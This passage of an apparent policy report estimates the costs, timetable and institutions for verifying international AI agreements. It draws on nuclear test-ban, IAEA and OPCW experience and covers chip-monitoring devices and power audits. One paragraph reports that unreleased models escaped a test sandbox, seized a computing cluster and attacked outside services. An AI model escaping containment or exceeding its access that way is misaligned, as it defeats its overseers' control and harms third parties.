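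The Institute for Progress puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. It also cites estimates from RAND, an American research organization, of $37–50 million for a proof of concept of a highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger version. RAND's figures are for a building that protects one country's models from theft, and one that two rivals run together would probably cost more.

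For joint trials, the institute proposes a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught. Each team would get a cluster using less than a megawatt. One megawatt can power about 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. The low estimate covers two such clusters and 100 people for three years. The high estimate covers six larger clusters and 300 people.

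Deployment costs depend mainly on how many monitoring devices inspectors need. The low case covers 10 million chips, about half the world's advanced AI chips, with one device per hundred chips. The high case covers about 20 million chips, with one device per eight-chip server. The prices of $5,000 and $10,000 per installed device are guesses, since nobody yet sells one that rival governments accept. Inspectors would also need their own chips to re-run some of the work done on the monitored chips. The estimates set the number of inspectors' chips at 0.1 or 0.3 percent of the number covered. They also double the price of the inspectors' chips to pay for buildings, networks and security.

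The upkeep estimate assumes that inspectors replace a fifth of the equipment each year. The nuclear monitoring network shows why this cost can't be small. In 2025 the CTBTO gave maintenance or technical help to more than 130 stations, over 40 percent of those it had certified.

| Stage | Low assumptions | Low cost | High assumptions | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 5 years | 100 people, one $30 million cluster, one $37 million secure site | $267 million | 500 people, three $50 million clusters, two $345 million secure sites | $3.3 billion |
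| Joint trials, 3 years | 100 people, two $30 million clusters | $180 million | 300 people, six $50 million clusters | $1.2 billion |
| Deployment | 100,000 devices, 10,000 chips for re-running work | $1.1 billion | 2.5 million devices, 60,000 chips for re-running work | $28.6 billion |
| Total before routine use | | $1.5 billion | | $33 billion |
| Upkeep, per year | A fifth of the equipment, 300 staff | $340 million | A fifth of the equipment, 2,000 staff | $7.7 billion |

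Most of the gap comes from the number of devices. The devices cost $25 billion in the high case, three times as much as everything else before routine use. If research showed that one device per hundred chips was enough, the high case would cost $23 billion less, a saving of about seven times its research budget. Over the first ten years of operation, upkeep would make up about 70 percent of the total cost in either case.

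The budget omits electricity, computing time that companies lose to inspections, and intelligence work to find hidden sites. It also assumes the number of chips stays the same. If that number doubled before deployment, the cost of deployment would roughly double.

Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that direct inspection costs would be similar to, or lower than, the costs states already accept for checking civilian nuclear material. He assumed that inspectors would rely on features built into the chips and that research would keep those features affordable. His estimate suggests a cost nearer the low case, but there were far fewer AI chips to inspect in 2023.

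These costs are small compared with the size of the AI industry. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter. The CTBTO's yearly budget is about 0.12 percent of that revenue, and research and joint trials together would cost between 0.4 and 4 percent of it. At $30,000 each, the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would be worth about $600 billion, so even the high estimate for deployment is about 5 percent of the hardware's value. But the industry's size does not make governments willing to pay. The CTBTO was about $22 million short at the end of 2025.

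### How cheaper monitoring can extend an agreement

Lower monitoring costs can also help an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have paused developing more capable AI. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up with the frozen frontier. The other country would have less time to detect the violation and respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter it.

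The agreement can hold as long as this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the response time starts at 12 months and shrinks to 5.7 months by the end of the second year. The monitoring becomes too expensive when the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

Gan's results suggest that the amount of monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the response time. Halving the price of monitoring therefore lowers the critical response time to about 3.4 months, and the agreement can hold until month 31.8. Doubling the price raises it to nearly 14 months, more than the countries have even at the start, so the agreement can't work. If both countries instead carry out verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can hold until month 25.5.

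These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months, so they are not forecasts. The relationship between price and duration is more plausible than the exact number of months. Even the longest of these periods is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan discusses. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and begin the pause in 2035.

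### How long it would take

The timetable below assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. Its durations are rough judgements from the nuclear cases and published estimates for AI:

| Step | Fast | Slow | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree which claims to check | 6 months | 2 years | Hardly |
| Build prototypes | 1 year | 4 years | Yes |
| Attack and repair them | 1 year | 3 years | Yes, up to a point |
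| Test them jointly | 18 months | 6 years | Hardly |
| Make and install them | 1 year | 5 years | Yes |
| Run the system on trial | 1 year | 2 years | No |
| Total | 6 years | 22 years | |

Funders can pay several teams to build prototypes at once, as they did with the xenon detectors. The fast case allows two years to build and repair prototypes, close to Scher and Thiergart's estimate for one version of FlexHEG. One funder's call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms HEMs*, favours firmware updates and additions to existing chips over new chip designs, and seeks mechanisms that developers could introduce within one to five years.

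Joint testing is much harder to speed up. Each side has to examine the other's equipment, raise objections and examine the revised version. The Trilateral Initiative spent six years on plutonium monitoring without completing this process. Hiring twice as many engineers would not have halved the time, because security officials still had to approve the equipment.

If money makes some of the steps k times faster, the total time is

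T = S + P/k

where P is the time for the steps that money can shorten and S the time for the rest. In the slow case P is 12 years and S is 10. Making the first group four times faster cuts the total from 22 years to 13, and 10 of those are for agreeing on claims, joint testing and the trial run. In the fast case, the same improvement cuts six years to just under four.

The fast case roughly matches the few years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues expect, but only if rival governments cooperate from the start. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish at the beginning of 2033.

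That may be too late for an agreement to slow automated AI research. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' research by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR, which evaluates AI, estimates that machines will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If those forecasts are roughly right, the first agreement would have to rely on methods that already exist, such as large-scale inspections or even shutting down data centres.

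Governments could save time by starting joint tests with crude devices while research continues. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to build small demonstrations from ordinary parts. These could use a smartNIC, which is a programmable network card, or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The smartNIC is easier to use in experiments, but the FPGA is better for security. Inspectors and hosts could practise together with either one before the real device is ready.

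There are few partners for such tests. The post describes the community working on treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent". A more hopeful sign is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China and Western countries. It discusses how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both trust, but says that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

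Governments could start with a weak AI inspection system and strengthen it later. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems had followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which led governments to strengthen the inspections. Starting with limited AI inspections would let governments build experience, but they would have to accept gaps for several years.

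### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Several differences between AI and nuclear weapons should make prototype inspection systems cheaper to build but finished ones harder to keep up to date. These differences do less to shorten joint testing.

A bhangmeter from the 2020s detects the same double flash from a nuclear explosion as one from the 1960s, but the chips and software that AI inspectors monitor will keep changing. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, which would be roughly an elevenfold increase over a two-year development project. Inspectors might therefore have to replace equipment every three years instead of every five, which would raise the low estimate for yearly upkeep from $340 million to about $490 million.

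Software also lacks a fixed physical signature. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are studying how AI models work internally, but that their methods cannot yet provide evidence all experts would accept. This makes rules about a model's behaviour slower and more expensive to verify. Even a perfect count of the operations used in training would not show whether the agreed limit made AI safer, which governments would still need to know. Nuclear negotiators did not have this problem with a test ban, because it prohibited the explosions they wanted to prevent.

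AI chips are concentrated in fewer places than the test-ban stations, which are spread over 89 countries, so installing devices costs less and fewer governments must agree to host them. Hidden chips could offset part of the saving. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence that secret sites with about 10,000 H100 chips can be detected comes from a single analysis, and that they did not examine deliberate concealment in depth. They also suggest that legal and commercial obstacles, or objections over national sovereignty, may stop inspections before technical limits do.

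Commercial demand should lower research costs and the price of components. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for Progress, points out that data-centre companies could use verification to prove that nobody had altered their customers' work. It also argues that chip makers could export more widely if they could show how buyers were using their products. The institute still recommends public funding. Its more recent report says that most of the promising methods have not become working prototypes, and that industry will not finish developing them alone because the technology is too far from being a commercial product.

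AI can now do much of the engineering. The Institute for Progress describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. Salaries account for $200 million of the $267 million in the low research estimate, so using AI could reduce that total considerably. AI could also speed up the search for flaws in each prototype.

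The same abilities help attackers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An inspection device would have to withstand attacks by models at least that capable, which raises security costs. Having an AI design the device would not make a rival trust it more, so the rival's own experts would still have to examine it.

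AI could also reduce the number of inspectors. The Institute for Progress describes an AI inspector that would read confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. It would serve as an information barrier, like the plutonium detectors with their red and green lights, but could handle much more complicated questions. Both sides would have to trust the model, the chips it ran on and the process that erased its memory. Such an inspector might save a good deal on staff after deployment but require longer joint tests beforehand.

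### Programmes that failed early

The nuclear record probably makes success look more likely than it is. All six cases lasted long enough to leave budgets, equipment and official histories, and participants wrote many of the accounts. Projects cancelled after a year or two are much harder to find, and their costs are missing from the table.

The Government Accountability Office's study of 91 technology projects offers a partial correction, because users eventually deployed the results of only 17. At that rate, a funder would need to support about five projects to get one that users deploy. Funding one team for each of the eleven tasks on Baker and colleagues' list would produce only about two technologies that users deploy. The low research budget is based on about nine people per task, which is hardly enough for several competing teams, so the cost of reliable equipment may well be closer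 to the middle of the range.

Secrecy could bias the record the other way, since a government might have solved a warhead inspection problem quickly and never published the solution. The detection record has a similar gap. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems, but they had faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undetected violation would not be counted as a failure.

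## Which institutions could fund and run AI inspection

Test-ban monitoring passed from one institution to another as it moved from early research to routine use. ARPA paid for seismic arrays, government scientists from many countries tested a network together, and the CTBTO now runs it. AI inspection would probably also have to move between institutions. The table compares six types of institution that supported nuclear verification.

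| Institution | Nuclear example | Stage it suited | How it got its money | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence research agency | ARPA | Research and large prototypes | Defence budget, justified by the need to watch Soviet tests | Dropped projects when its priorities changed |
| National laboratory | Los Alamos and Sandia | Work that requires weapons secrets | Energy and defence budgets | Built warhead detectors that no treaty used |
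| University consortium | Two American groups in succession | Early research and training | Five-year grants of about $5 million a year | Had little access to real warheads |
| Standing expert group | Group of Scientific Experts | Shared design and joint trials | Members' national budgets | Could not make governments negotiate |
| Treaty organization | CTBTO | Deployment and sustainment | Assessed contributions | Members paid late and froze the budget |
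| Philanthropy | Seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Quick experiments that a government opposes | Foundation grants | Could not pay for permanent operation |

Defence agencies could spend the most, but they could also withdraw quickly, as ARPA did in 1976 when it decided to shrink the Norwegians' array. Foundations acted fastest but gave the least money. A treaty organization seems the safest choice for equipment that has to run for decades, because its members are legally obliged to pay, although two of these organizations were in financial trouble in 2026 despite that obligation.

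### When the largest payer stops paying

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the United States. Dallafior had written to staff that the OPCW's largest contributor had not yet paid in full for the year.

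Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) that the unpaid total was about €20 million. It said Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, had told every branch of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027.

The shortage came while Syria's new authorities were giving inspectors access that the Assad government had never allowed, as the Government of Canada (2025) told the other members a year earlier. The OPCW might now have to pause the destruction of banned munitions there. Koblentz (2026) had already warned in October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW also had little slack in its budget because members had agreed not to raise their assessed contributions for 2026.

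The IAEA's funding troubles lasted longer. In November 2025 the EU (2025) was worried about the agency's "serious liquidity situation". Unpaid contributions had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had billed for 2025, and the EU called the increase unprecedented. By June 2026 more than half of the members had not paid that year's bill, and the director general said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann (2026) blame the wealthiest members. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late.

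A simple formula shows how much this concentration matters. If spending is even through the year and everyone else pays on time, an organization can operate for

M = 12 × (1 − s + r)

months, where s is the share of the budget that goes unpaid and r is its cash reserve as a share of the budget. With a quarter unpaid and no reserve, the money lasts nine months. If the United States and China both paid the IAEA nothing, it would last 6.6 months.

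The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports the idea. The operating budget in the IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* is €436.1 million, so the reserve would be about €36 million, enough to cover one more month of operations. The IAEA would need a reserve of about €196 million to last the whole year without its two largest payers.

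Governments sometimes pay their overdue contributions. In September 2026, the United States paid the UN $725 million towards its debt (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, 2026). But an inspectorate can't easily rehire specialists who left while it was short of money. Bad accounting rules can make a shortage worse. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026).

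This weakness would be worse in an AI agreement, because the main funders would also be the main countries under inspection. If the United States and China each paid half, either could shut down a shared inspectorate within six months by withholding its contribution. If upkeep cost $340 million a year, the low estimate, a reserve to cover one country's share for a year would need to hold $170 million.

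The United States and China could instead each pay to inspect the other. A government that stopped paying would lose its view of its rival's data centres, so it would have a selfish reason to continue. The arrangement suits two rich rivals but not smaller countries, which would depend on what the two governments chose to tell them.

### The IAEA's support programmes

The IAEA relies on outside funding for some of its new equipment. When the NPT came into force, the agency became responsible for inspecting countries with large nuclear industries, but it had neither suitable technology nor a research programme to develop it. The United States began a support programme for the agency in 1977. *Evolution of a safeguards support program* describes it as originally a five-year, $5 million plan.

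That plan is still running almost fifty years later. *IAEA Safeguards and technical support programs* reports that it provided $6.9 million a year around the end of the 1980s, a tenth of the IAEA inspection department's budget. Pepper (2016) gives $12 million for the 2016 budget year and a total of more than $220 million for over 1,200 tasks, an average of roughly $180,000 each. Britain's programme is similar but smaller. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* reports more than £5 million for over 35 tasks in three years, or about £140,000 each.

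The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) describes how the agency gets technical help from governments. IAEA staff write a request for something they need, such as a better seal or a field test at a nuclear plant, and a coordinating office sends it to governments that might help. If a government accepts, it and the IAEA each name a person to run the task, and the two sides review progress at least once a year. At the end, IAEA staff record how they are using the result.

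In the United States, an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory manages the tasks, and a committee from the State, Energy and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the funding. The people who will use the equipment decide what to ask for, a government pays for it, and a laboratory or company builds it. Much American verification research has lacked such a link to its eventual users.

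China also has a support programme, one of 21 in 2020. An AI inspectorate could send the same request to the United States and China, get two competing devices, and let each country try to defeat the other's. The CTBTO benefited from this kind of competition when it tested four xenon detectors side by side.

The IAEA has no dedicated research budget and depends on what governments choose to fund. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists "no annual commitments" among the benefits for donors, which is presumably why so many have joined. The inspection department's unfunded work grew from €45.7 million in 2018–19 to €65.6 million in 2020–21. Support programmes are a good way to develop new equipment, but they are too unpredictable to pay inspectors' salaries.

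### An expert group before a treaty

Brazil and Norway proposed the UN expert group on nuclear disarmament verification that should start work in 2027. *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a June 2024 consultation on the plan. Experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons would preserve what earlier projects had learned, develop tools for future agreements and train specialists around the world.

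The Group of Scientific Experts, which spent twenty years preparing the test-ban network, is the obvious model. Dahlman, who chaired it, thinks its formal link to the disarmament conference was important because it made governments more willing to send experts and invest in monitoring stations. He doubts that occasional meetings and publications can achieve much on their own. If he is right, AI specialists from rival countries need a mandate from their governments in addition to workshops.

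The new group has a harder task than the test-ban experts, who had one kind of signal to study and one network to design. The Brazilian and Norwegian representatives said their group would prepare approaches to problems that future negotiators might face, rather than design a particular system. This open mandate makes it easier for governments to join, but it also makes it harder for engineers to know when they have finished. Participants in VERTIC's 2017 workshops wanted a similarly flexible mandate that would suit supporters of both immediate abolition and gradual steps.

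Participants at those workshops also hoped that a General Assembly mandate would bring long-term funding, perhaps supplemented by a voluntary trust fund. The UN's cash problems make that option less attractive now. At the 2024 consultation, participants were still asking who would pay for the group, who its members would be and where it would be housed.

For AI, a smaller group with a narrower task seems better. The American and Chinese governments could ask twenty or thirty engineers to work out how to confirm the number of chips in a data centre and measure the power they use. The engineers would not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. The group could produce a tested procedure but, like the seismologists, it could not make either government sign an agreement.

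### A project at a national laboratory

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government took direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. One of its seven recommendations is a separate verification project at an Energy Department laboratory, to keep open the option of an agreement with other countries if the main project turned out to be too dangerous.

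She suggests Sandia, which already does research on remote sensing and verification. Staff there could study whether power use reveals forbidden training and how to find undeclared data centres. She would put the project outside the secret AGI programme, with less demanding security clearances, so it could work with foreign researchers. NVIDIA would help design chip monitoring features under a defence contract, which the government could require the company to prioritize.

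Sandia is a sensible choice for building prototypes. It has secure buildings and staff who are used to designing equipment for hostile users, and it made electronics for the Vela satellites. The project wouldn't need to wait for a government AGI programme, since most of the work would be the same if private companies continued to lead AI development.

The main objection is that Chinese officials have little reason to trust a monitor from an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They would want to examine it thoroughly, and probably to build their own. Russian and American laboratories dealt with this problem by developing the AVNG plutonium detector together, and an AI project would likewise need a Chinese partner. The project would also depend on a government that might be racing to build the technology the project was supposed to help limit. That government could easily cut funding for a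 small team with no treaty to support.

### An IAEA for AI

People have often proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and critics have often called the comparison unworkable. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes no side but examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks which have a counterpart in AI.

She gives her highest feasibility rating to a public database modelled on one that IAEA analysts use. Software would collect news, patents, company announcements and shipping records, label them by country and company, and pass them to people to check. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a middling rating because they depend on the companies' goodwill. A full list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because someone would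 first have to create a body with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easy a tool is to introduce rather than how much cheating it would catch. Public announcements, for example, would not reveal a data centre that a state is hiding. Inspectors would need the hardware list before they could enforce almost any limit on computing, so its low rating is a reason to start negotiating for it early. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a chip register, partly because they assume strong political support.

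The best argument for an agency is that it could compare many kinds of evidence and keep them confidential. IAEA analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what public sources show, so a state that cheats has to keep all three consistent. A permanent agency also retains its experts between crises.

The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers recognized by the NPT accept inspections of civilian sites voluntarily and can exclude their weapons programmes. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries most advanced in AI, which the IAEA inspects least. It would also depend on American and Chinese money, as the IAEA does. A joint inspectorate run by a few governments would be quicker to set up and could become a wider agency later, but it would give other countries less say over a technology that affects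 them too.

### Who may inspect the equipment's design

Whichever institution builds a monitor, both the inspecting country and the host have to know what is inside it. One option is to let only the two governments examine it. This protects commercial secrets and hides flaws from outside attackers, but other countries have to trust the two governments. Another option is to publish the whole design, as Britain and Norway did with their plutonium detector. This lets any competent engineer look for weaknesses, including engineers who want to exploit them.

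Publishing the design of a shared AI monitor seems better than keeping it secret, though its cryptographic keys would stay secret. The device has to remain secure against a state that has examined every part of it, so hiding the design offers little protection. Chip makers are unlikely to publish their processor designs, which is a good reason to put the monitor outside the chip.

Publishing a monitor's design does not prove that the installed monitors match it. The host can take apart a random sample to check, but this is much more likely to catch widespread tampering than a single bug. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 monitors and the host takes apart 500. If the supplier has tampered with 100 of the 10,000, the host has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one contains a spying device, the chance of finding it is 5 percent.

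The host can reduce the remaining risk by randomly assigning monitors to racks after delivery, so that the supplier cannot target the most secret work with a bugged device. It can also require all monitors to send their data through one gateway that both sides check. Taking apart 500 devices at $5,000 each would cost $2.5 million, which is a reasonable amount to spend to get a host's consent.

### Developers as toolmakers

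Weapons laboratories built most of the instruments for nuclear verification because they knew what readings a bomb produced on a detector. AI developers similarly know how a training run appears in logs and power readings, and how an operator might disguise one. They also own the chips and models that engineers need for realistic tests.

Los Alamos had little conflict of interest in Vela because it was building sensors to watch other countries' explosions. A company that designs the monitor for its own data centres would have a greater conflict. It might leave out an awkward measurement, or know about a weakness that nobody else has found.

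Complete separation could also stop the people who assess risks from communicating with those who decide how to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report on how the US government assessed risks, mainly from hazardous chemicals. The council wanted a clear distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it but, for that reason, did not recommend separating the staff entirely. For AGI, she still favors a team that only assesses risk, given the stakes.

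A workable compromise is for developers to supply chips, sample logs and engineers, while an independent team decides what the monitor must detect. That team would keep some of its test cases secret until the design was final, and would publish the failures. The contract could also reward a builder whose device survives attack. On a $10 million contract, the builder would earn a fee of between $155,000 and $1.49 million under the scale used for TRW's Vela satellites.

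### Steady money without a treaty

Verification research has continued most reliably when someone also wanted the results for other reasons, as the armed forces did with the detection satellites. For AI, that could be intelligence agencies, export-control officials or cloud customers.

Funding from intelligence agencies has a drawback for equipment that a rival must accept. A Chinese inspector would have good reason to suspect a monitor paid for by an American intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies can keep funding the search for hidden sites, but shared devices should have a civilian sponsor whose accounts outsiders can read.

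A law can also help. The law that protects American nuclear detection sets a minimum capability rather than preserving a particular project. A similar law for AI might require a government to maintain a tested method for counting chips and a team able to use it within six months.

Philanthropists could protect a small core team by paying in advance. The sum they need today to provide c dollars a year for n years is

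F = c × (1 − (1 + i)^−n) / i

where i is the return on investment after inflation. Fifty people at $400,000 each cost $20 million a year. At a return of 4 percent, about $162 million would support them for ten years, whatever happened in Washington or Beijing. That is a large grant for this field, though less than the low estimate of $267 million for a five-year research programme. The danger is that the team spends ten years on tools that no government wants, so the donors should make part of the money depend on joint tests with a likely user.

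### Dividing the work

The allocation below assumes that the United States and China are willing to test equipment together but have not agreed on a treaty.

| Stage | Who leads | Who pays | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Universities and defence research agencies | Each government, with foundations filling gaps | Grants of at least five years |
| Prototypes | A national laboratory and hardware firms in each country | Each government | Competing designs and independent attackers |
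| Joint trials | A small expert group | Each government pays its own costs | A narrow written mandate |
| Deployment | A joint inspectorate | Each government pays to inspect the other | Published designs and random placement |
| Sustainment | The inspectorate, and perhaps later an agency | Participating governments, plus support programmes for new devices | A reserve worth half a year's budget |

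The low research estimate was for 100 people. A reasonable split, at $400,000 per person, would put 40 in national laboratories ($16 million a year), 30 in universities ($12 million) and 20 in independent attack teams ($8 million). Foundations could fund the other ten ($4 million) to build Krawec's public database and look for hidden sites. Most of the later trial staff should come from these teams, so that people who know the prototypes' weaknesses are present when the other country examines the prototypes.

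AI inspection could begin with equipment that data centres already run, much as nuclear detectors are carried on GPS satellites. Operators have power meters on many racks and replace those meters at their own expense. Dahlman saw a similar advantage in seismology, where scientists have built many stations as good as the official ones. He warns that a system fixed by treaty can become obsolete while scientific equipment keeps improving.

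The inspectorate could not simply trust an operator's meters. It would put its own sealed meter on each power line entering the site and compare the totals:

U = P_in − (P_racks + P_other)

where U is the unexplained power, P_in the supply from outside and any generators on the site, P_racks the total that the operator's meters report, and P_other the power for cooling and everything else. If a site takes in 10 megawatts, its racks report 7.5 and the other equipment uses 2, then 0.5 megawatts is missing. That is enough for roughly 500 H100 chips, so inspectors would have a reason to visit. The check works only if they find every power source and can measure the cooling fairly accurately.

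If meters of this kind replaced 80,000 of the 100,000 new devices in the low deployment estimate, they would save $400 million, not counting the cost of sealing and checking them. They would not replace network taps or re-running logged work, because a power reading reveals little about what a chip is calculating. An operator could also remove or change a meter during an upgrade, just as the Air Force could leave nuclear detectors off a new satellite. The agreement should therefore require a standard connection for monitoring equipment and advance notice of any change, so that inspectors can test the replacement before the operator removes the old meter.
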